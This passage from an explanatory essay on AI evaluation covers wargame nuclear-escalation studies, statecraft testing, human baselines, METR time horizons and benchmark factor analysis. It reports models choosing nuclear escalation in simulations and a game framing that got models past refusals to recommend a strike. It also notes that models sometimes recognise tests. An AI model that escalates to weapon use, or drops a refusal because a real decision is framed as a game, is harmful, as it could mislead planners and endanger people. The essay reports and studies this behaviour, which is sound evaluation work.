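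Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models seemed willing to use nuclear weapons "without reservations" in several scenarios. However, Claude never went as far as all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Gemini chose it deliberately once.

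GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. It rarely reached the level of tactical use in games without a deadline and lost all of them against the other models, but in games with a deadline it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. A tester who ran only the open-ended games might have concluded that the model avoids escalation. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

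### What a move in a game shows

The rules of Payne's simulation reward escalation. In each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may be the cause. The rules are a simpler explanation, because a concession loses territory and saving lives earns no reward. But they don't explain all of the models' behavior, since GPT-5.2 often showed restraint in the open-ended games, to its disadvantage.

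Another strategy game supports the same conclusion. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 two-player matches, and the dominant pattern was a rush to launch nuclear weapons. *Age of LLM* attributes this largely to the game's rules, under which players launch in secret and at the same time, and to a prompt that encourages them to seek victory. It does not treat the launches as a failure to understand deterrence.

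Describing a decision as a game can change what a model does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The models advised a fictional country whose opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians.

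Even within this game, launch rates depended on language, which should not matter. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. In another experiment with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often included a moral objection to launching that was not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear weapons.

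GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | The model's task | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | Advise a real country in a single decision | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne's simulation | Lead a fictional superpower over many turns | Tactical use or a higher level in 64% of games |
| Touchent's board game | Advise a country that is safe from retaliation | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

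The first two results differ partly because the tests count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance in every turn would add up to about 28% over a game. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the rules, prompts and available actions, and possibly from Payne's count including threats. None of these percentages measures the model's general tendency to use nuclear weapons.

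Betraying an ally is a normal part of playing Diplomacy, and friends do not usually treat it as evidence of bad character. Likewise, a model that takes a simulation for a game may be following the aims the game gives it. Models sometimes recognise tests, so testers cannot assume that they treat a fictional crisis as real. Launches in such a simulation show that a model can choose to launch under those instructions. To learn how the game framing affects behaviour, researchers would have to give the same models the same decision, once as a game and once as a real request, and compare the results. Touchent mentions the refusals as a reason for the game format but does not report how often they occurred.

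The results still matter for safety, because a user could describe a real decision as a game. Armed forces also run wargames to explore how a crisis might develop, so a model's conduct in a wargame is direct evidence about one real use. If a model escalated far more readily than human leaders do, it would mislead planners even if it had no access to weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract simulations offer limited insight into real escalation. It instead uses more concrete scenarios, including a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human players.

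### Why statecraft resists testing

Governments already use general-purpose AI. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI has agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that testing has not kept up and identifies three obstacles.

One problem is that the possible situations and actions have no fixed limits. A Diplomacy player cannot change the rules, but governments can negotiate new institutions or abolish old ones. They can also combine sanctions, aid, secret assurances and legal commitments in countless ways. The problem appeared on a small scale when models rejected both options on arms control.

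Another obstacle is that the facts are disputed and partly hidden. Governments conceal what they want and bluff about what they will do, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. If a country makes a threat and its rival backs down, the rival may have been afraid or may never have intended to attack. A tester who marks the threat as the correct answer has assumed that the threat worked.

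The third obstacle is that defining success is a political choice. A government may want security, trade, international standing and re-election. These aims can conflict, and its ministries and citizens may rank them differently. A benchmark that gives one point for a signed agreement rewards signing over holding out for better terms.

Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of papers and similar works published since 2018, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 (about 0.015%) that evaluate AI on statecraft. Five dealt with real-world foreign policy or military decisions, and seven used stand-ins such as the games Diplomacy and Civilization. Most AI papers have no reason to discuss foreign policy, so the count is more informative than the percentage, but it is probably too low. It appears to omit the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which Pozniak and Sania cite, and the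 search could not cover classified tests. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be small for systems that armed forces already use.

### Testing the parts of a negotiation

Pozniak and Sania propose that testers divide the work officials do into limited subtasks and test a model on each one, instead of asking whether the model is good at foreign policy. People would then combine the results and remain responsible for the decisions. For each subtask, the test-maker would state what can be checked directly, what needs expert judgement and what has no answer. Pozniak and Sania give five examples but do not try them on a real negotiation.

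The Camp David talks of September 1978 make a useful trial. US President Jimmy Carter spent 13 days mediating between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since the war of 1967. Egypt wanted all of it back, and Israel wanted protection from another attack. They agreed that Israel would withdraw and Egypt would limit its forces there. The five subtasks would look roughly like this:

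| Subtask | The work at Camp David | What a grader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping actors and constraints | Set out each side's aims and limits | Whether the map is complete and cites its evidence |
| Detecting signs of escalation | Judge Sadat's threat to leave the talks | Whether the estimate fits the evidence and admits uncertainty |
| Generating options | Find arrangements for the Sinai | Whether the options are lawful and state their drawbacks |
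| Reviewing draft language | Look for gaps in the proposed terms | Whether the review catches unclear obligations |
| Tracking compliance | Compare forces in the Sinai with the agreed limits | Whether the counts match inspectors' reports |

Compliance tracking comes closest to having a ground truth, because inspectors can count soldiers and tanks. Experts would have to judge how well an AI maps the parties' interests and generates options, but they could agree on many of these judgments. For example, a map that included Egypt's demand for the Sinai but omitted Israel's concern about an attack would be clearly inadequate. A list of options that only divided the territory would also be inadequate, since the eventual solution was to return the land and restrict the forces on it.

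A prediction about Sadat's threat to leave is harder to grade. He prepared to go, but Carter persuaded him to stay, so even in this smaller task, nobody knows whether he would have carried out the threat. A grader could check whether a system gave sensible reasons and expressed suitable doubt, but could not mark its prediction right or wrong. With many such threats from different negotiations, a tester could check whether those the system rated 70% likely to be carried out were carried out about 70% of the time. But mediators intervene to stop threats from being carried out, which would distort the count.

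A test of draft review can reward an AI for warning that a term is unclear and leave negotiators to decide what to do about it, which is the division of labour Pozniak and Sania want. For example, Carter believed that Begin had agreed to freeze new settlements in the West Bank for as long as talks on Palestinian self-government continued, while Begin said he had agreed to three months. A good reviewer would have pointed out that the length of the freeze was unclear. Insisting on an exact date might have prevented the later dispute, but it might also have ended the talks.

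Language models are trained on accounts of Camp David, which contaminates the case as a test, since a system could suggest limits on Egyptian forces because it has memorized the outcome. Test-makers could disguise the countries, as in the nuclear scenarios based on historical cases, or use unpublished records. But governments are reluctant to release such records, and the most informative ones are often the most sensitive.

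The subtasks also leave out some of the most important work. After early meetings between Sadat and Begin went badly, Carter mostly kept them apart while the American team carried drafts between them. None of the five subtasks would test whether a system could recommend this. A tester could add a subtask on how to run the talks, but would have to know in advance that it mattered.

Mistakes can also pass from one subtask to the next. People who combine the results should catch some of them but may miss others, especially if a wrong account of Israel's aims makes a poor list of options look reasonable.

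Pozniak and Sania therefore want testers to compare people working alone, models working alone and the two together. This is feasible for a single subtask, such as finding unclear clauses. Graders of the whole negotiation would have to decide which team did better, and they could use different standards. An Egyptian official might judge by the return of the Sinai, and an Israeli official by the security of the border. A Palestinian, whose leaders had no seat at Camp David, might judge by the self-government that the accords promised but later talks failed to deliver.

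## Human performance as the yardstick

The result of comparing models with people working alone, as Pozniak and Sania propose for diplomacy, can depend on which people are chosen. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, made more errors than one human annotator but about half as many as the other, so whether it exceeded human performance depended on which annotator it was compared with.

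"Human-level" is an incomplete description without details of who the people were, what tools they had, how long they worked and what they were paid. A contractor paid the same fee for careless and careful work has less reason to check the arithmetic than an accountant who signs the accounts. The description also needs a point of comparison, because a model that beats the average professional can still lose to the best one, and even a model that beats the best one can lose to a team whose members check each other's work.

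### Twelve accountants

In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports a study in which Mercor hired 12 accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. Barton calls them junior, although all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years' experience. They worked on four month-end closes, in which a company settles its books for the month. For each close, they had to find the right numbers in a company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

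Without AI, the accountants scored about 37% on average, with results ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

GPT-5, an earlier model, scored about 69% on the same tasks, nearly twice the accountants' average but well below their best results. Its developer could have called it superhuman based on the average, while a sceptic could have pointed to the best results and said it had not yet caught up with a good accountant.

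Opus 5's 20 perfect attempts are strong evidence about these four tasks, though a model that failed 14% of the time would still get 20 in a row right about 5% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about accounting in general, because repeating four tasks does not sample any new ones. Twelve people are too few to show how well American accountants would do on average, but the 63-point gap is too large to be due to an unlucky choice of participants.

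The human average is low partly because of how the tasks were designed. The task writers wanted to stump AI models, so they added realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that built on one another, and overlooking a single number could ruin most of a table. They expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The 37% average therefore doesn't mean that accountants usually get a month-end close wrong. At work, they could also ask a colleague and would know the company's files from the month before.

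Mercor's full-size tasks would have been even less suitable for one person. Several experts can spend tens of hours building such a task, and Barton thinks a single accountant would need similar time and help to complete it. Simplifying the tasks made a human score possible, but that score does not apply to the full benchmark.

Barton also compares costs. Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each grading criterion it met, and the accountants, at the US median wage for their profession, cost $10.35. Much of this difference comes from the accountants' lower accuracy, because time they spent on criteria they missed still counted toward their cost. If they had met every criterion in the same time, they would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, still 18 times as much as the model. An employer would also have to pay someone to review the model's table.

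Mercor sells expert-written tasks to AI companies, and Barton concludes that benchmarks should move towards work that people cannot do or that would cost too much. Such benchmarks need many experts to build, so the conclusion suits Mercor's business. But Barton points out that the tasks tested what AI does best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out talking to clients and asking the right questions. The study supports the narrow claim that a leading model was faster and more accurate than licensed accountants working alone on well-defined accounting tasks of this kind.

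### How METR calculates a time horizon

The accountants' scores were a mark for models to beat. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead uses people to measure the length of tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that agents seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps, which makes task length a natural scale for their ability.

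The first step is to time people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people it timed as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up after three hours, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes.

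An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β determines how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose that α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with time in minutes:

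| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 14% |

This agent has a 50% time horizon of just over two hours but an 80% horizon of only 26 minutes, so it would seem much less capable to someone who needs reliable work.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may do much better on some than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

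The human reference is also someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. A person who already knew the code would finish sooner, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts doing their usual work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes, however, that leaving out failed attempts biases the times downward. It also reports METR's ratings of the tasks on 16 signs of messiness. The average task had 3.2 signs and none had more than eight, so the tasks are tidier than most real work.

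### Running out of long tasks

METR can precisely estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time only if the agent fails a fair number of the longer tasks. But most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and she counts only 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

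Human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR could not get enough valid timings for 29% of the suite's 228 tasks, so it used expert estimates, which are more common among the long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly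 every 3.6 months. METR (2026) puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. The human times for the added long tasks are estimates, so the yardstick at this end of the scale depends partly on judgments about how long people would need.

METR has added tests of work that requires judgement, and these are not scored automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, though ratings have risen from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

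Researchers can also follow progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that the index correlated closely with the logarithm of the time horizon before the time-horizon measure saturated. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts index scores into METR-style horizons and compares them with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

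Part of this gap may come from the choice of human reference. An employee who knows the project needs less time than METR's newcomer, so the same task would count as shorter. Converting from index scores also adds error. But familiarity alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, and OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

### Task difficulty and human ability

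How long a task takes depends partly on who does it. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, a professional with investment banking experience estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task. The analysts who did the tasks took more than 18 hours on average, with times from 6.5 to 35 hours. The times varied partly with the analysts' familiarity with similar work and partly with extras such as slides. The same agent, completing half of these tasks, would have a longer horizon by the analysts' times than by the professional's estimates. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits METR-style curves to mathematical programming puzzles, also warns that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline.

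Errors in human completion times affect estimated time horizons more than the rate at which those horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also double, but the growth rate would stay the same.

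That reasoning fails if the error changes with the length of the task. METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If so, a task recorded at eight hours might take the people who did the short tasks 16 hours. METR's chart would then understate recent models' horizons relative to those of earlier models, and so understate how fast AI has improved.

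METR's formula assumes that each doubling in the time people need for a task makes it harder for a machine by the same amount, which may not be true even when the same people are timed on every task. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The assumption fits well outside the two-to-30-minute range, but nobody knows whether it holds for tasks much longer than METR's.

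This is a problem for *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human times for tasks that nobody has timed people doing. It uses METR's tasks to fit the relation between how hard a task is for AI and how long it takes people, then applies that relation to other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GDPval. The method saves a lot of money, but its estimates will be wrong wherever the relation changes. And because the times are inferred from models' results, they cannot serve as an independent standard for judging models.

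Another way to avoid depending on human speed is to count the steps in a workflow, such as opening a file, finding a clause or entering a total. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and could not recover from errors, it would complete a workflow of 69 steps about half the time, and a tester could report its horizon as 69 steps.

A step has no fixed size. Reading the eight important contracts in Harvey's Crestview task could count as one step, eight steps or several hundred. Steps also vary in difficulty. For example, renaming a file is easier than deciding whether a contract threatens a merger. People and agents may also take different steps to complete the same task. METR observes that agents often write code in one go, while a person would work through several versions.

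*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that use a computer, suggests that counting steps would not solve the underlying problem. Tasks that took people longer also took agents more steps, but human time was less closely related to whether agents succeeded. Of the tasks that a skilled user could finish in under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for agents, compared with 76.3% of those that took more than two hours. The short tasks were often hard because of what the agent had to see and click on, which a count of steps would not measure either. Testers would also have to convert steps into human time to compare the two kinds of horizon, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out. Without that conversion, a manager who knows what a day's work looks like would learn little from a horizon of 400 steps.

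### When the expert is wrong

Timing people on a task is useful only if someone can tell whether the answer is right. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, the research engineer Florian Brand says that even the leading experts who now write test questions are sometimes slightly wrong. He has repeatedly seen an AI correctly solve a question that the expert who wrote it had answered incorrectly.

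Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose that an expert's answer key is wrong on 3% of items, that the model makes its mistakes independently, and that a tester looks at the items on which exactly one of them is right:

| Model's true error rate | Share of these items on which the key is wrong |
|---|---|
| 40% | 4% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 1% | 75% |

The tester can safely trust the expert's answer key when a weak model's answer differs from it, but when the strongest model's answer differs, the model is right three times out of four and is marked wrong. Because of errors in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 97%, and a less accurate model that shared some of the expert's mistakes could score higher.

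Keeping only the questions that models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did before expert review, can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model's correct answer counts as a failure, so the question passes the filter.

An inexpensive remedy is to have other experts compare the two answers without knowing which came from the model. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so this can work even when none of these experts could have solved the problem. It works less well when they cannot follow the solution or when the wrong answer is more persuasive.

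An expert does not need to follow every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Experiments can play a similar role in software and the natural sciences. A tester can run a program to see whether it is faster, or make a proposed material and measure its strength, without knowing the answer beforehand. However, an experiment answers only the question it was designed for, so a faster program may still have a security flaw. Laboratory work can also take months.

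Testers can judge business decisions by their outcomes, without asking an expert to decide the right price for a drink. In Vending-Bench, which ChinaTalk also discusses, a model runs a virtual business, manages its stock and bargains with suppliers to earn revenue. But the simulated customers may not behave like real ones, and a model can earn as much through luck as through good decisions.

Measuring real outcomes avoids the problem of simulated customers, but the outcomes can arrive too late to help in choosing a model. A court may not interpret a contract until years after a system drafted it, and most contracts never reach a court.

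## Whether one score can stand for many domains

Testing AI separately on contracts, month-end closes and business decisions is slow and expensive. If systems that do well in mathematics also do well in law and accounting, a buyer might need only a few tests rather than one for each kind of work. Scores on existing benchmarks tend to rise together, but a buyer could rely on this only if the pattern is strong enough to distinguish between similar models and extends to untested work.

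### The general factor

Suppose researchers test many AI models in four fields and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one test predict scores on the other perfectly, and 0 means that they are no help. The results might look like this:

| | Law | Medicine | Programming | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Medicine | 0.72 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
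| Programming | 0.72 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Accounting | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 |

A single hidden ability could produce this table if it correlated with the law test at 0.9, with medicine and programming at 0.8 and with accounting at 0.7, and the tests had nothing else in common. The correlation between two tests would then be the product of their correlations with the ability, which for law and accounting is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Statisticians call the ability a general factor and its correlations with the tests loadings. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which averages about 65% here.

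The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and attributed this to a general intelligence. AI models show a similar pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, with an average loading of 0.81.

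A general factor summarises the correlations between tests without explaining them, and it may not capture them fully. If programming and accounting correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.56, the general factor could not account for the excess, and the researchers might add a second factor for whatever those two tests share.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single scale is useful partly because models rarely have scores on all the same benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that recent models have no scores on many early benchmarks, while benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench did not exist when the early models came out. Epoch AI's index gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models that have scores on more than one. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks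 in the index.

The index gives every model a capability, much as chess players have a rating. Every benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale, and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark results, without using release dates or computing power. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

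Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. For GPT-5 on ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or 0.97, and the formula gives an expected score of 72%. The same calculation for three models gives:

| Model | Index value | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
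| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 91% | Over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well if their capability is near 145, but barely separates today's best. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range of capability.

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record when Epoch AI's newsletter reported it on November 11, 2026. Six days later, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

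Small differences in score mean little. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, but their 90% intervals, each about six points wide, overlap almost completely. Scores can also change after publication because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score was initially 166 and had risen to 169 by November.

### What the overall number hides

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for some domains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. A company that chose between them for programming by overall score would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

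Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index puts the same two models in the opposite order. GPT-6 Astra scores 61, five points below Fable 5.1, according to the company's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Different tests and weights can produce such a reversal even if every individual score is correct, as in Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance. The newer pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tied on Epoch AI's index, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra leads, however, on the company's separate tests of robotics and of building interactive 3D scenes.

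The choice of benchmarks in an index also affects which systems look capable. Epoch AI's index leaves out benchmarks scored by Elo rating because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very good in its field.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether benchmarks that imitate paid work add anything to a general index. It uses scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 6, 2026, for 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Each configuration is a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting. Four of the benchmarks are "economic": GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work in a computer's command line), τ³-Banking (banking support) and τ²-Bench (customer service with tools). The other eight test academic knowledge, scientific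 programming, physics, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

Zhu set four hypotheses, one with two parts, before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | Supported |
| The factor follows release date | At least 30% of its variation | 50.5% | Supported |
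| Adjusting for date weakens the factor | A fall of at least 15 points in its share | 14.9 points | Failed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor that meets the counting rule | None | Failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A gain clearly above zero, on most of the four benchmarks | A small gain, on three of four | Supported |

The clearest result is that one factor dominates. All pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. To count factors, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random numbers. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it carries in units of one test, so the eigenvalues of 12 tests add up to 12. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of all variation, and random scores would rarely produce a first eigenvalue above 1.79. The second was 0.91,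 well below the threshold of 1.57 for counting a second factor.

To test the hypothesis about dates, Zhu subtracted from every score the part that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, but the miss means little because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the fall was 24.1 points when the analysis used only one configuration per model. Zhu also acknowledges setting the threshold after misreading an earlier study, but left it unchanged.

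The failure of the hypothesis about a separate economic factor is more informative. Even after the adjustment for date, parallel analysis found only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks all loaded on one of them, at 0.50 to 1.01. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, also loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. If that factor is real, it does not seem to be specific to paid work.

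### Why several factors still predict better

To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. One method used a simple average of the 11 scores, and another used three factors calculated from them. Each prediction was for models that had not been used to fit the method.

The average accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations, about 9%. Squared error, the measure Zhu used for the hypothesis, fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. For τ²-Bench alone, the interval included zero.

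This is consistent with the finding of a single factor. Parallel analysis counts a second factor only if it accounts for about as much variation as one and a half tests, but a smaller pattern can still improve a forecast. Similarly, general fitness may explain most of the differences in people's running times over several distances, but knowing that someone is a sprinter would still improve a prediction of their 100-metre time.

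However, the gain depended on the prediction method. It appeared with ridge regression and elastic net, which add up weighted inputs. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, three factors did much worse than the average on all four benchmarks, increasing the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Zhu gives more weight to the first two methods because they predicted better with either kind of input, and because 96 configurations are few for tree methods. This is reasonable, but the plan had not specified a method in advance.

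The gain also doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, because three factors improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks too, by slightly more on average. Some of the improvement may come from better weighting, since a simple average counts all 11 tests equally, while a regression on three factors can give more weight to the most relevant ones. When Terminal-Bench v2.1 was hidden, for example, the 11 still included a close relative, Terminal-Bench Hard. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test of whether general scores can replace them.

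The remaining error is nearly half a standard deviation. Zhu's standard deviation covers old and new models together, so that error could easily exceed the difference between two leading models. A buyer can therefore rely on an average to tell a weak model from a strong one, but much less to choose between two strong ones.

### One factor, three or eight

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Maimon and colleagues found eight, according to Zhu.

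| Analysis | Data | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis, with a Bayesian version as a check | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then tests of fit | One general and one narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Kaiser's rule and a target for total variation | Eight |
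| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One |

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the factor accounts for more variation than a single test. The rule is lenient when there are many tests and few models. If 60 models got random scores on 44 benchmarks, more than a dozen eigenvalues would be above 1, and the largest would be above 3. Parallel analysis corrects for this by keeping only factors with eigenvalues larger than random data would produce. Some of the eight factors may still be real, since 44 benchmarks probably cover more kinds of ability than 12 do.

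The rule for choosing the number of factors can change the answer on the same data. On Zhu's 12 benchmarks, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both give one factor, but a criterion that rewards closeness of fit gives four. Parallel analysis also suggested one factor for Ilić and Gignac's data, but models with one and two factors both fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor behind all 12 tests, plus a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

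Studies that report a single factor often also find correlations that the factor does not explain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes one general factor on a public leaderboard, but scores on two tests that depend on accurate knowledge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), were more strongly correlated than the factor could explain.

So the analyses disagree less than their counts suggest. Most find one large dimension and several small ones, and the rule determines how many of the small ones are counted. The large one appears in quite different data. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one dimension accounts for 75% of the variation across eight tests in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. That result supports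 Zhu's less than one from independent data would, because both use Artificial Analysis' scores.

### Why the scores rise together

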